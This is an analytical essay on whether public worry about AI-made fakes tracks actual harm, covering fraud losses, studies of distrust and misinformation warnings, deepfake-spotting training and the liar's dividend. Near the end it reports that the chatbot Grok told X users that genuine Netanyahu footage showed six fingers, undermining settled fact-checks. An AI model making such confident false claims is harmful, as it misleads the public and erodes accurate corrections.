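Official figures therefore cover fraud of all kinds. In 2024, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in losses to internet crime, most of it fraud. UK Finance, the British banking industry's trade body, counted £1.17 billion stolen through fraud. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre put losses at A$2.03 billion, and Singapore's police put them at about S$1.1 billion. The table converts these figures into US dollars per inhabitant and sets them beside the surveys on false information.

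| Country | Reported losses per inhabitant, 2024 | Worry about false information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | About $137 | 19% call made-up news a very big problem (2024) |
| Australia | About $49 | 36% call made-up news a very big problem (2024); near the top of 48 markets for concern (2026) |
| United States | About $49 | 65% concerned, three points above the average (2026) |
| United Kingdom | About $22 | Near the top of 48 markets for concern (2026) |

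Singapore had by far the highest losses per person and the lowest worry. Its losses per person were nearly three times Australia's in the year when Singaporeans were about half as likely as Australians to call made-up news a very big problem. The UK had the smallest losses but ranks near the top for concern.

The four agencies count different things, which weakens the comparison. The British total covers fraud on bank accounts and cards, while the American one depends on victims filing complaints. People in Singapore may also be more willing to go to the police. But the gap between Singapore and the UK is about sixfold, and under-reporting would have to be very large to account for it. Nobody knows how much of any of these totals involved AI, and voice cloning has improved since 2024.

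The consultancy Deloitte forecast in 2024 that generative AI could push US fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The 2023 figure must include a great deal of fraud that didn't involve AI, because the FBI recorded $12.5 billion in losses from internet crime of every kind that year. People often quote the forecast as if it covered only AI fraud.

Surveys by companies that sell protection against scams have a similar problem. Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* reports a poll by Malwarebytes, which makes security software, in which half of 1,500 adults in five countries said they had encountered an AI-driven scam in the past year. In the Alan Turing Institute's 2024 British survey, only 9.0% said they had ever come across a deepfake impersonating someone they knew for fraud. Scams have probably spread since then,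 but the main difference is that the Malwarebytes figure also covers personalised messages and manipulated product reviews. Neither figure measures how many people lost money.

### Whether worry surveys could register these harms

A Singaporean who has lost their savings to a fake broker has little reason to think of that loss when an interviewer asks about made-up news. The parents of a schoolgirl targeted with a sexual deepfake likewise have little reason to think of it when Pew asks about threats to their country. The Eurobarometer's question about AI-made fakes is closer to these harms, but it is also partly about false information.

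Even a perfectly worded national survey question would show little change as people became victims. Suppose that 70% of a country is already worried, that 2% of people become victims, and that every victim then worries. If 70% of the victims were already worried, the national figure would rise by 0.6 points, well within the margin of error of about three points for a typical poll of 1,000 people. If four friends or relatives of each victim also became worried, the rise would be about three points, but many victims tell nobody. News coverage could change the figure much more, but the change would then reflect the coverage.

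Questions about personal risk better show whether people distinguish between being fooled by a fake and being depicted in one. In both the Alan Turing Institute's British survey and eco's German poll, about twice as many people feared or expected that a fake would fool them as that one would show them in a sexual or damaging way, so people seem able to tell these dangers apart. Crest Advisory, a research company, asked a less specific question. According to Inter Press Service, nearly three in five people in the UK told the company that they worried about becoming victims of "deepfake abuse", which might mean either.

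In the Alan Turing Institute's survey, women feared sexual deepfakes more than men did. Most of the images made with Grok showed women, which fits this pattern, but in the ten-country survey more men than women reported being victims. Whether women's greater fear tracks harm therefore depends on which evidence one trusts. If the men in the ten-country survey were mostly victims of blackmail, both sexes could be worrying about real but different dangers, and a single question about sexual deepfakes would not distinguish between them.

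The Disrupting Harm surveys are the best source for testing whether worry tracks harm, because they covered both children's worry about sexual deepfakes and their experience of them. Researchers could check whether victims worry more than other children in the same country, which would avoid most of the problems caused by differences in willingness to disclose between countries.

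## Worry and general distrust

High worry about false information may come from general distrust rather than from exposure or harm. Worry, or the warnings that increase it, could also cause distrust by making people doubt reliable news.

### Doubting everything and doubting the right things

General distrust lowers belief in true and false items alike, so it can leave discernment, the gap between the two, unchanged. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, therefore also measure skepticism bias, the share of true news people reject minus the share of false news they accept. A group that accepts 50% of true headlines and 20% of false ones has a skepticism bias of +30 points. A group that accepts 80% and 50% has the same discernment but a skepticism bias of −30 points.

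Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 articles covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. On average, people rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, a large gap. They also had a small skepticism bias of 0.32, meaning they doubted true news slightly more than they believed false news. Among the roughly 42,000 participants whose individual ratings were available, four in five rated true news as more accurate than false news, and 59% leaned towards doubt.

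That lean towards disbelief may partly come from the choice of headlines. Most of the studies used false headlines that fact-checkers had already debunked, which may be easier to recognise than the average false story. Three American studies instead collected fresh headlines automatically, and their participants leaned towards belief.

People were also much more sceptical of news that suited the other political side, by 0.78 standard deviations, but showed no significant bias against news that suited their own. An average over the whole public can therefore look like general distrust when each side mostly doubts the other's news.

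### Trust in news

Surveys of trust give the simplest test of whether worry is a symptom of distrust. In the Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026), 37% of people said they trusted most news most of the time, the lowest share since the institute began asking in 2015, after three years at 40%. Trust fell significantly in 29 of the 48 markets. Concern about fake news rose by four points over the same year and fell only in Brazil. These averages are consistent with distrust producing worry.

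Individual countries fit this pattern less well. In the Philippines, trust fell from 38% to 28%, the steepest drop in the survey according to Vera Files, yet concern hardly changed. Portugal is among the five most worried markets, although it had high trust in news in 2022. Slovakia is among the five least trusting, but surveys a few years ago found less concern there than in the UK or the United States. The figures don't all come from the same years, and four or five countries are weak evidence, but these cases make it unlikely that distrust of news explains most of the differences in worry between countries.

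Americans fit the distrust explanation even less well. Only 25% trust the news, and only 15% of those on the political right do. If distrust of news produced worry, American conservatives should be among the most worried people anywhere, but in Pew's 2025 survey they were much less worried than liberals. Pew asked about "false information online", and that wording may explain some of the gap. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, asked Americans about "made-up news and information" instead, and Republicans still rated it a smaller problem than other respondents did (5.2 against 5.7 on a seven-point scale). Republicans were also more likely to say that politicians like them are often falsely attacked for spreading misinformation. Some people who distrust journalists probably also distrust their warnings about misinformation.

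The Reuters Institute attributes part of the fall in trust to a change in where people get news. Only 22% trust the news they see on social media, so overall trust should drop as more people rely on it, even if nobody changes their mind about any newspaper. A rough estimate treats overall trust as an average of trust in social media news and trust in other news, with social media weighted at 30%, the share of people whose main source is social media or video networks. Trust in other news would then be about 43%, and a three-point fall in overall trust would require about 14% of the public to switch to social media in a single year. The share who mainly rely on it rose by eight points in five years, so the shift probably explains well under one point of the latest fall.

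Political events may explain more of the fall in trust in news. The institute points to instability, attacks on journalists and declining trust in leaders. It also found that trust in the best-known news brands held up better than trust in news as a whole. In the five countries with the largest falls, overall trust dropped much further than trust in any single brand. Many people therefore seem to trust news in general less than they did, but still trust the outlets they know.

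### Believing that other people are gullible

People can also worry because they distrust other people's judgement. Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, surveyed about 300 adults in the UK and 300 in the United States. They tested five possible predictors of how dangerous people thought misinformation was, including dislike of new technology and a belief that the world is dangerous. The strongest was the third-person effect, the tendency to think others are more easily misled than oneself.

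Respondents rated how far they agreed that various people can identify false news, on a scale from 1 to 7. In the UK, they gave themselves 5.1 on average, their friends and family 4.2, and people in general 3.5. Across the UK and the United States, 77% thought people in general were more vulnerable than they were, and 18% thought the opposite. The correlation between this gap and worry was 0.28 in the UK and 0.30 in the United States. It came mainly from low ratings of people in general, while ratings of friends and family were not significantly related to worry.

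A correlation of 0.3 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Even together, the five factors accounted for only about 10% of the differences in worry in each country. Altay and Acerbi did not measure trust in news, so we cannot tell from their surveys which of the two matters more. But belief in a dangerous world did not significantly predict worry in either country after they controlled for the other factors, which counts against the idea that worry about misinformation is simply general anxiety.

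Many of the 77% may really be better than average at recognising false news, since both samples came from an online panel and the typical participant had a bachelor's degree. They still seem too pessimistic about everyone else, given that four in five people in Pfänder and Altay's data could tell true headlines from false ones. However, those people were rating headlines for researchers and may be less careful when scrolling.

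In a second pair of surveys, Altay and Acerbi showed people alarmist headlines about misinformation. For each extra point of worry, people's willingness to share the headlines rose by about half a point on a six-point scale. If worried people do share such headlines, they may worry others, and a country's level of worry could rise without any new fakes. However, few people who say they would share a headline do so when given the chance.

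### What correlations leave open

Part of any link between worry and distrust arises because survey questions about the two can in effect measure the same opinion. Hameleers, Brosius and de Vreese found that people in ten European countries mostly associate misinformation with politicians, corporations and foreign actors, according to the HKS Misinformation Review. Someone who believes that their government lies will report both distrust of the government and worry about misinformation.

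How people respond to false information also varies with whether they think it is deliberate. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Hameleers, van der Meer and Brosius (2020), in *Feeling “disinformed” lowers compliance with COVID-19 guidelines*, surveyed people in the United States, the UK, the Netherlands and Germany. People who thought information about the virus was inaccurate were willing to look for more of it and to follow official guidelines. Those who thought it was deliberately misleading were less willing to do either. A question about worry alone would group the two together, even though only the second group seems to have lost trust in official sources.

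The survey cannot show that feeling deceived made people disobey the guidelines. People who already distrusted the government may have rejected its advice and called it disinformation because of that distrust. A third factor, such as a government that had misled the public, could also produce both attitudes.

Following the same people over time helps to show whether worry or distrust comes first. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch describe an American study by Jones-Jang and colleagues (2021), in which people who thought they saw more misinformation later became more politically cynical. This fits the idea that worry leads to distrust, but something else, such as reading hostile political news every day, could have caused first one and then the other. To rule that out, researchers have to change how worried people are and see whether their distrust changes too.

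### What alarming articles do

In May 2022, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch randomly assigned 1,790 American adults from an online panel to three groups of roughly equal size. One group read an alarmist article on disinformation, modelled on ordinary journalism. Another read a balanced article that cited the same studies but added research showing that disinformation reaches few people and has limited effects. The third read nothing. All participants then answered questions on seven-point scales.

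| Outcome | Alarmist article | Balanced article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disinformation seen as a problem | +0.17 (0.03 to 0.32) | −0.81 (−0.98 to −0.63) |
| Satisfaction with US democracy | −0.19 (−0.37 to −0.01) | No significant change |
| Support for restricting false speech online | +0.19 (0.01 to 0.38) | No significant change |

The figures are differences from the group that read nothing, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Neither article significantly changed people's acceptance of election results or their support for democracy as a system.

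The alarmist article had small effects, about a tenth of a standard deviation each, perhaps partly because people were already so worried (an average of 5.6 out of 7) that one more warning could add little. Two of the three intervals barely exclude zero, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch tested seven outcomes, so one or both of these results could be due to chance.

The balanced article reduced worry almost five times as much as the alarmist one increased it. If worry made people dissatisfied with democracy, those who read the balanced article should have become clearly more satisfied, but their satisfaction did not change. The alarmist article may have affected satisfaction in some other way, for example by giving readers the impression that society is in decline. Or worry may be easy to change for a few minutes without affecting deeper attitudes.

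Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect small effects to add up because people read many such articles over the years. That is possible, but their experiment did not test it. They also did not ask whether participants believed particular news stories, so the experiment shows at most that alarm can cause dissatisfaction, not general distrust.

### Warnings that lower belief in true claims

Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, measured belief directly by running the same experiment in late 2022 with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on an imitation of Facebook containing a fact-check, tips for judging news, or news coverage of misinformation. Each came in two versions, one typical of current practice and one meant to cause less distrust. A control group received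 none of these. Everyone then rated three true claims and two invented ones from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 4 ("very accurate").

The table gives the American results as changes in average rating compared with the control group.

| What people saw | Belief in false claims | Belief in true claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fact-check focusing on who made the claim | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Fact-check focusing on the claim | −0.37 | No significant change |
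| Tips for spotting fake news | −0.14 | No significant change |
| Tips for spotting biased news | No significant change | −0.10 |
| News coverage of misinformation, without context | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| News coverage saying that misinformation is limited | −0.27 | −0.13 |

Ordinary coverage of misinformation lowered belief in true and false claims by almost the same amount, as one would expect if it caused general distrust. Fact-checks did much better, and in the United States only they improved discernment. Telling people that misinformation is limited did not prevent the loss of belief in true claims.

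In Poland, four of the six versions lowered belief in true claims, and coverage without context made people worse at telling true from false. In Hong Kong, no change was significant. The Hong Kong sample was younger, and Hoes and colleagues suggest that participants there may have had more practice with corrections.

Two other results make the findings less alarming. Trust in institutions such as journalists, scientists and the government mostly did not change, so people doubted particular claims without losing faith in the usual sources. When Hoes and colleagues questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects had disappeared. This is evidence against the idea that single warnings have a small permanent effect, although someone who sees a new warning every few days might never have time to recover.

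Other experiments have found similar side effects. In *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate Cancer News* (2024), brief tips on judging health news made American adults more suspicious of both inaccurate and accurate stories about cancer. People with the most false beliefs about cancer benefited most, so the same tips might help some readers and mislead others. Altay and Acerbi cite an experiment by Ternovski and colleagues in which alarmist stories about deepfakes made people more sceptical of both real and fake videos.

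### When more doubt means more mistakes

Whether such a warning helps depends on how much of what people see is false. Suppose, as an invented example, that a warning cuts the share of false items people accept from 30% to 22%, but also cuts the share of true items they accept from 80% to 68%. Suppose also that 6% of the items they see are false, about the share of TikTok posts on public affairs that SIMODS found to be AI-made misinformation. Of every 1,000 items, 940 are then true and 60 are false. Before the warning, people wrongly reject 188 true items and accept 18 false ones, a total of 206 mistakes. Afterwards, they reject about 301 true items and accept 13 false ones, a total of 314 mistakes, so the error rate rises from about 21% to 31%.

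The error rate is (1 − p)(1 − t) + pf, where p is the share of items that are false, t is the share of true items people accept, and f is the share of false items they accept. The table applies this formula to the same warning with different values of p.

| Share of items that are false | Errors before the warning | Errors after the warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| 6% | 20.6% | 31.4% |
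| 25% | 22.5% | 29.5% |
| 60% | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| 80% | 28.0% | 24.0% |

The warning reduces mistakes only when more than 60% of items are false. Even on French TikTok in spring 2025, where fact-checkers put the share of false items at 43%, it would cause more mistakes than it prevented. The break-even point is the drop in acceptance of true items divided by the combined drop for true and false items, here 12 ÷ (12 + 8). It would be lower for a warning that reduced belief in true items less.

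The same formula can be applied to the American results of Hoes and colleagues if we roughly assume that acceptance changes in proportion to average ratings. Fact-checks that focus on the speaker would then reduce mistakes only when more than about 23% of items are false, and ordinary coverage of misinformation only when more than about 47% are. Fact-checks that focus on the claim might reduce mistakes even when far fewer items are false, because they did not significantly reduce belief in true claims.

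The calculation so far treats all mistakes as equally bad. With 6% of items false, the invented warning causes 113 extra rejections of true items for every five false ones it stops people accepting. For the warning to be worthwhile, accepting a false item would have to be about 24 times as bad as rejecting a true one. That is unlikely for most political news but quite plausible for a phone call from a supposed relative asking for money, where wrongly rejecting a real request means a second call and accepting a fake one may cost thousands. Advice to be suspicious of everything could therefore be useful against fraud but harmful when people read the news.

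### Training people to spot deepfakes

A better approach would be to teach people what fakes look like, so that they doubt fakes more without doubting real images. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) tested five types of short training on 1,200 Americans. One group read tips about common errors in AI images, such as extra fingers and impossible shadows. A second got the same tips with example images, and a third played a game in which they looked for the errors. A fourth practised on ten images with feedback, and a fifth read about how image generators work. All participants, including an untrained group, then judged ten fake and five real images. The researchers later repeated the experiment with 600 people.

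| Training | Fakes spotted, first study | Real images accepted, first study | Fakes spotted, repeat | Real images accepted, repeat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 61% | 84% | 68% | 83% |
| Written tips | 69% | 83% | 80% | 78% |
| Tips with example images | 74% | 80% | 81% | 83% |
| Game | 66% | 81% | 78% | 75% |

Tips with example images raised the share of fakes people spotted by 13 percentage points in both studies. Neither practice with feedback nor reading about image generators made a significant difference in either study. Geissler and colleagues conclude that training can improve discernment without making people more sceptical of real images.

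The evidence for the second half of that conclusion is weak. The researchers tested whether any loss of belief in real images was smaller than five points, and in the first study the test was inconclusive for every kind of training. For tips with example images, the interval ran from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine. In the repeat, the game caused a statistically significant drop of more than eight points in acceptance of real images. The results for tips with example images are more encouraging, because the four-point loss in the first study almost vanished in the repeat.

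When most images are real, a 13-point improvement in spotting fakes can fail to reduce total mistakes if people also become a few points more suspicious of real images. At a realistic level of exposure, with 6% of images fake, people trained with example images would make slightly more mistakes than untrained people based on the first study (20.4% against 17.4%) and slightly fewer based on the repeat (17.0% against 17.6%). The game would raise the error rate in the repeat to 25%.

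The benefits also faded. Two weeks after the first study, no kind of training gave a significant advantage. In the repeat, only the group trained with example images still did better, spotting 78% of fakes compared with 69% for the untrained group. Geissler and colleagues suggest that longer or repeated training might last better. But they also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which repeated training on synthetic faces made people more likely to judge images of any kind fake, probably because the training included no real ones. Future courses could mix real images with the fakes. In Geissler and colleagues' study, the feedback group practised on equal numbers of both and did not become more suspicious of real images, but it did not get better at spotting fakes either.

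### When distrust is reasonable

Doubt is a mistake only when it makes people's beliefs less accurate. Pfänder and Altay cite research in the United States and Europe in which the public's trust in different news outlets closely matched professional fact-checkers' ratings. They add that low trust in news on social media may be good if that news is less accurate on average. The low shares of people who trust social media news (22%) and news overall (37%) may therefore reflect sensible judgement about sources. Someone who switches to TikTok and becomes warier is responding correctly to worse information, even though a pollster would record a loss of trust.

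Jungherr and Rauchfleisch limit their criticism of alarmist warnings to Western democracies. They say disinformation poses greater risks in countries with weak media, such as Myanmar and the Philippines, in places like Taiwan that face long-running foreign campaigns, and in countries at war, such as Ukraine. Altay and Acerbi likewise accept that alarm may be justified where misinformation is common. The fall in trust in the Philippines may therefore be a reasonable reaction to the political attacks and fragmented media there, and the 28% who still trust the news are not necessarily the best informed.

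Serbia and Slovakia are a similar case. The Reuters Institute found that people there are among the most likely to say that politicians, media owners and organised crime influence the news and that experts have little say. Both countries are also among the five with the lowest trust in the news. The survey does not establish whether these suspicions are justified, so it cannot show that people there are too cynical, as critics of alarmist warnings could argue. If politicians and owners interfere with much of the coverage, a campaign to restore trust in the news would lead Serbs and Slovaks to believe more falsehoods.

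## The liar's dividend

People who have learned to doubt true reports may also be easier to fool with a false denial. The American law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) named this problem the liar's dividend in *Deep Fakes*. They argued that once the public knows how convincingly AI can fake video and audio, more people will believe someone who is caught on a genuine recording and calls it a deepfake. They expected the dividend to grow as campaigns to educate the public about deepfakes succeed. If they are right, public worry can itself cause harm, whether or not it matches the number of fakes.

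The argument assumes that people believe fakes are common, that they cannot check a recording themselves, that the accused loses little by denying that it is real, and that listeners who are unsure give the accused the benefit of the doubt.

### Expecting fakes and checking recordings

Awareness of deepfakes has spread. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) found in *The Liar's Dividend* that 22% of the Americans they surveyed in February 2021 had never heard of software that makes fake video. In November 2022 the figure was 8%, although they recruited the second group through a different company.

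People can know that deepfakes exist without thinking they are common. The cross-national polls measure how worried people are or how often they say they encounter falsehoods, but not what share of damaging recordings of politicians they believe to be fake, which the liar's dividend argument depends on. The true share is also unknown, because the SIMODS samples cover posts on public affairs in general, and leaked recordings are a small and unusual part of those. The public probably expects more fakes than it used to, but nobody knows whether it expects too many.

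People can check some kinds of recording better than others. In the detection experiments, volunteers did little better than chance with portraits, but those who could hear were right almost nine times in ten with clips of people talking. *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, by Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, tested 2,215 people on real and fabricated political speeches and found that fakes voiced by the latest text-to-speech software were harder to recognise than the same fakes voiced by an actor. Checking by ear has therefore probably become harder as the software has improved.

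Few people have time to check much of what they see. In Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026), Alberto Fittarelli, a senior researcher at the University of Toronto group, which investigates digital threats, called verifying everything "incredibly exhausting" and said that not everyone can do it. Journalists and fact-checkers can do the work instead, but that helps only people who hear about the result and trust it.

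### Why expecting fakes helps a liar

A simple probability model with invented numbers shows how the dividend works. Suppose damaging recordings of politicians keep appearing. Politicians always deny the fake ones. They deny the real ones half the time, and otherwise apologise or say nothing.

If 950 of 1,000 such recordings are real, and politicians deny all 50 fakes and half of the real ones, then 475 of the 525 denials are lies. A listener who hears a denial should therefore still be about 90% sure that the recording is real. But if listeners think that only 700 of the recordings are real, they expect 300 honest denials and 350 lies. A denial then leaves them only about 54% sure, even though the number of fakes and the politicians' behavior are the same.

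After a denial, a listener's confidence that the recording is real equals rd ÷ (rd + 1 − r), where r is the share of recordings that listeners think are real and d is the share of guilty people who deny. The table shows the resulting confidence.

| Share of recordings listeners think are real | One in ten of the guilty deny | Half of the guilty deny | All of the guilty deny |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
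| 95% | 66% | 90% | 95% |
| 85% | 36% | 74% | 85% |
| 70% | 19% | 54% | 70% |

If half of the guilty deny, a fall in r from 95% to 85% lowers confidence after a denial by about 17 percentage points. A deepfake warning that makes people slightly too suspicious of recordings could therefore help liars considerably.

The last column shows a limit on the dividend. If every guilty person denies, listeners learn nothing from a denial and stay as sure as they were. A false denial is most useful when few people try one. But guilty politicians are still better off where people expect fakes, because listeners there start out 70% sure instead of 95%. With r at 70% and half of the guilty denying, listeners lose 41 points of confidence, 25 of them before the politician says anything.

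*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly models the dividend as the doubt a listener still has about a genuine recording. By that measure, the dividend in the example is about 10% when listeners think 95% of recordings are real, and 46% when they think 70% are.

The model leaves out the listener's own judgement. Someone who is 54% sure that the recording is real after the denial may watch it and decide that it looks real. That should raise their confidence to only about 58% if they judge recordings as poorly as volunteers judged portraits, or to about 89% if they are as good as hearing volunteers were with talking heads. These figures assume that a denial does not change how the recording looks to people, but an experiment in Germany suggests that it does.

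Whether the 54% is a mistake depends on the true share of fakes. If 30% of damaging recordings are fake, listeners who assume 5% make the opposite error. They will be 90% sure that anyone who denies a recording is lying, when nearly half of those people are telling the truth. That error would hurt the victims of fakes, who need others to believe their denials. Worry therefore helps liars only to the extent that it makes people overestimate the share of damaging recordings that are fake.

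### American experiments with false denials

Schiff and colleagues tested whether false denials help politicians in five online experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants learned of real offensive or embarrassing remarks by one of four former politicians, two from each party. In two experiments, some participants watched a video of the remarks and others read a transcript. The other three used only text.

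Some participants then read a false claim of misinformation that the researchers had written and attributed to the politician. One version stressed how hard it is to know what to believe, and another blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters. A control group saw no response. All participants rated how willing they were to support, defend, vote for and donate to the politician.

The table gives the change in support compared with the control group, in standard deviations. The first experiment had 2,503 participants and its repeat had 4,432.

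| False claim | Text, Feb 2021 | Text, Nov 2022 | Video, Feb 2021 | Video, Nov 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stressing uncertainty | +0.19 | +0.24 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Blaming opponents | +0.15 | +0.21 | No significant change | +0.14 |

In the first experiment, 44% of those who read a transcript and no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32–34% of those who also read the politician's false claim. Across the experiments with text, blaming opponents raised support by 0.28 standard deviations among people from the politician's own party and by 0.17 among people from the opposing party. This fits the premise that denial carries little risk, at least for someone whom nobody has yet proved to be lying.

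Chesney and Citron were writing about video and audio, but the dividend appeared mainly with text, which people could always deny. Wording may explain part of the difference, because the politician in the video version claimed that somebody had made a deepfake, while the one in the text version only had to say that the story was false. The single gain with video is hard to interpret. By November 2022 more people knew about deepfakes, which would fit the theory, but the US midterm elections had also just happened, and partisan feeling may have made people more receptive to attacks on opponents.

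A false denial could help a politician because people believe it or because they like the politician better for fighting back. Earlier experiments found no consistent effect on belief, perhaps because the question was vague. The last experiment, which used only text and had 2,838 participants, asked whether the politician "really said" the words. In the control group, 44% thought so, compared with 36% and 35% in the groups that read the two false denials, so the denials did change some minds. But more than half of the control group did not accept the true report even without a denial, which suggests that many people give the accused the benefit of the doubt.

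Another of the experiments, with 2,996 people, tested the claim that stressed uncertainty against an apology and against a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The claim earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology but did not do significantly better than the plain denial. Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that today's dividend may therefore be no larger than the one liars have always had, though they add that plain denials may also have become more persuasive.

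A correction may cancel the gain from a denial. In one experiment, a denial that stressed uncertainty raised support for the politician by only 0.08 standard deviations, and the gain vanished when a fact-check followed. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because there was little gain to remove. The dividend could also be larger or smaller in real life, because participants read the denial right after the scandal, the scandalous remarks were fairly mild, and none of the politicians was still active.

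### A German test with video

Experiments on the dividend outside the United States are still rare. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) ran one with 182 people in Germany, mostly students, in early 2024, reported in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*. Participants watched genuine footage of an American state politician, Dade Phelan of Texas or Robin Comey of Connecticut, slurring during a speech, and read that the politician was allegedly drunk. They then read an invented response, either an apology or a claim that the video was a deepfake. The table gives average ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

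| Rating | After the deepfake claim | After the apology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phelan's leadership ability | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Comey's leadership ability | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| How manipulated Phelan's video seemed | 5.2 | 4.1 |
| How manipulated Comey's video seemed | 4.1 | 3.3 |

The gap in leadership ratings is roughly one standard deviation, about ten times the gap in support between the false claim and the apology in the American text experiment. Part of the gap comes from the harm of confessing rather than the benefit of lying, because an apology confirms the accusation. Without a group that read no response, we cannot separate the two effects, so the gap alone does not show that video no longer protects the truth. The participants also knew little about the politicians and could not vote for them, so they had few other reasons to believe or doubt them.

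The ratings of the videos are more informative. The deepfake claim made the same genuine footage look more manipulated. Even after reading a supposed apology in which Phelan admitted the video was real, people rated it at 4.1, where 4 meant undecided, so many were still unsure. But asking about manipulation may itself have made people suspicious. Grohmann and colleagues estimate that believing the video was fake explains only about a sixth of the effect on leadership ratings. Most of the advantage that politicians who claimed a deepfake had over those who apologised seems to have come from something else, such as looking less weak.

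As in most of the American experiments, the false claim did not significantly lower trust in the media. Schiff and colleagues found lower trust after a false claim than after an apology, but the apology may have raised trust by confirming that the journalists were right.

Neither research team manipulated participants' beliefs about how common fakes are. The experiments therefore show that a false denial can benefit the person making it, but they do not show that worry increases the benefit, as Chesney and Citron predicted it would.

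### A denial that failed in Sudan

In July 2023, three months into Sudan's civil war, a recording circulated in which the politician Mubarak Ardol and two other men spoke about the 2018 revolution and well-known political leaders. Ardol said in a public statement that opponents had made the recording with AI, and that this was easy because samples of the men's voices were publicly available. Later investigations found that the recording was authentic.

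Chesney and Citron described this situation, but Ardol gained almost nothing from it. Mohamed classified 105 of the most-liked comments under the statement on X and found that 91.4% rejected it, 1.9% believed it and 2.9% were uncertain.

About a third of the reasons Mohamed identified were arguments that AI could not have made the recording. Commenters pointed to overlapping voices, a satnav in the background, inside jokes and local slang. Others told Ardol to stand by his words or said that everyone had known his character for years. A few joked that he was too unimportant for anyone to bother faking.

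By contrast, the commenters who distrusted the AI-made recording of Sudan's army commander, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seldom mentioned AI, and 15% of the reasons Mohamed identified amounted to support for Burhan. The two cases suggest that people reached the verdict that suited their politics and used technical arguments when these helped. Ardol's critics already disliked him, so they did not want to give him the benefit of the doubt.

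Comments are an imperfect guide to belief, since people who post them tend to be more opinionated than those who don't. The sample favours popular comments, X's platform determines who sees a post, and Mohamed removed comments with obscene language. She also coded distrust of the whole post, including its caption, because commenters rarely said which part they doubted. The 91.4% therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten Sudanese disbelieved Ardol. A politician with a loyal following might also have had a much better reception.

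The commenters' best argument was that AI would have struggled to fake three people talking over one another in Sudanese Arabic. That was probably true in 2023, but as tools improve, fewer listeners will be able to rule out a fake on such grounds, and the same denial may be harder to refute.

### Denials in other countries

Politicians used this kind of denial before most of the public had heard of deepfakes. Schiff and colleagues describe two cases from 2017. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, called recordings in which he insulted women and Black people "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed they were genuine. He also accused opponents of releasing the tapes to spoil an event in honour of Martin Luther King. Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, questioned pictures of police violence in Catalonia, saying he had seen fake photos dating from 2012. Schiff and colleagues treat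 his remark as an attempt to discredit credible reporting. Some old pictures may well have been circulating, but that would not make the others fake.

Bashar al-Assad, then Syria's president, used the most general version of this defense when he dismissed a report by the human rights group Amnesty International by saying, "You can forge anything these days". His statement doesn't address the evidence in the report and could be used against any document, so nobody can refute it by checking a particular file.

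Checks don't always settle whether a recording is real. In Malaysia and Brazil, people continued to dispute whether videos that allegedly exposed politicians in sex scandals were deepfakes. These cases don't count as examples of the liar's dividend, because nobody has established that the denials were lies. They may still show why denial is attractive, since a guilty person who denies a recording is in the same position as an innocent one if experts cannot agree.

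A denial can help a defendant in court even if the judges reject it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, a 2026 article on the International Criminal Court, calls this benefit procedural value in its discussion of war crimes evidence. For example, a commander shown on video giving an unlawful order can say that somebody cloned the voice. Presumably the prosecution must then spend time and money proving that the file is authentic, while the claim takes the commander little effort to make. Surveys of belief would not measure this benefit.

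Denial can still hurt some politicians, however. Ardol's statement drew ridicule as well as disbelief, and a politician who denies several recordings that later prove genuine may not be believed the next time. Grohmann and colleagues leave open whether repeated claims eventually backfire, and no experiment described here tested more than one lie by the same politician.

### When the public doubts real footage unprompted

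People also reject authentic recordings when the person shown wants them to be believed. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave a televised press conference on 12 March 2026, during the war with Iran. Rumours of his death were already spreading, and some viewers noticed a frame in which one of his hands seemed to have six fingers. One post suggesting that the video was AI-made drew nearly five million views, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

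The footage was real. Yanatma explains that low-quality copies distorted the light on the hand, and that sharper versions show five fingers. Fact-checkers at PolitiFact found no other sign of alteration in the full recording, in which Netanyahu talked with reporters by video link. But Grok, the chatbot on X, told users that the image showed six fingers and called them a typical AI error. The Indian fact-checking site BOOM reports that Grok's answers undermined corrections that had already settled the question.

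A few days later Netanyahu posted a video from a café, holding up both hands so viewers could count his fingers. The Online Citizen's *Netizens cry deepfake as Netanyahu posts videos* (2026) reports that the café confirmed the visit to Reuters and shared photographs and surveillance footage, but users kept pointing out supposed irregularities in the new video.

The model helps explain why a second video did so little to convince doubters. Both videos came from the same government, so anyone who thought it had faked the first had no reason to trust the second. The café's photographs and footage were better evidence because they came from a source other than the government, but they reached people through a news agency that some doubters may not have trusted either.

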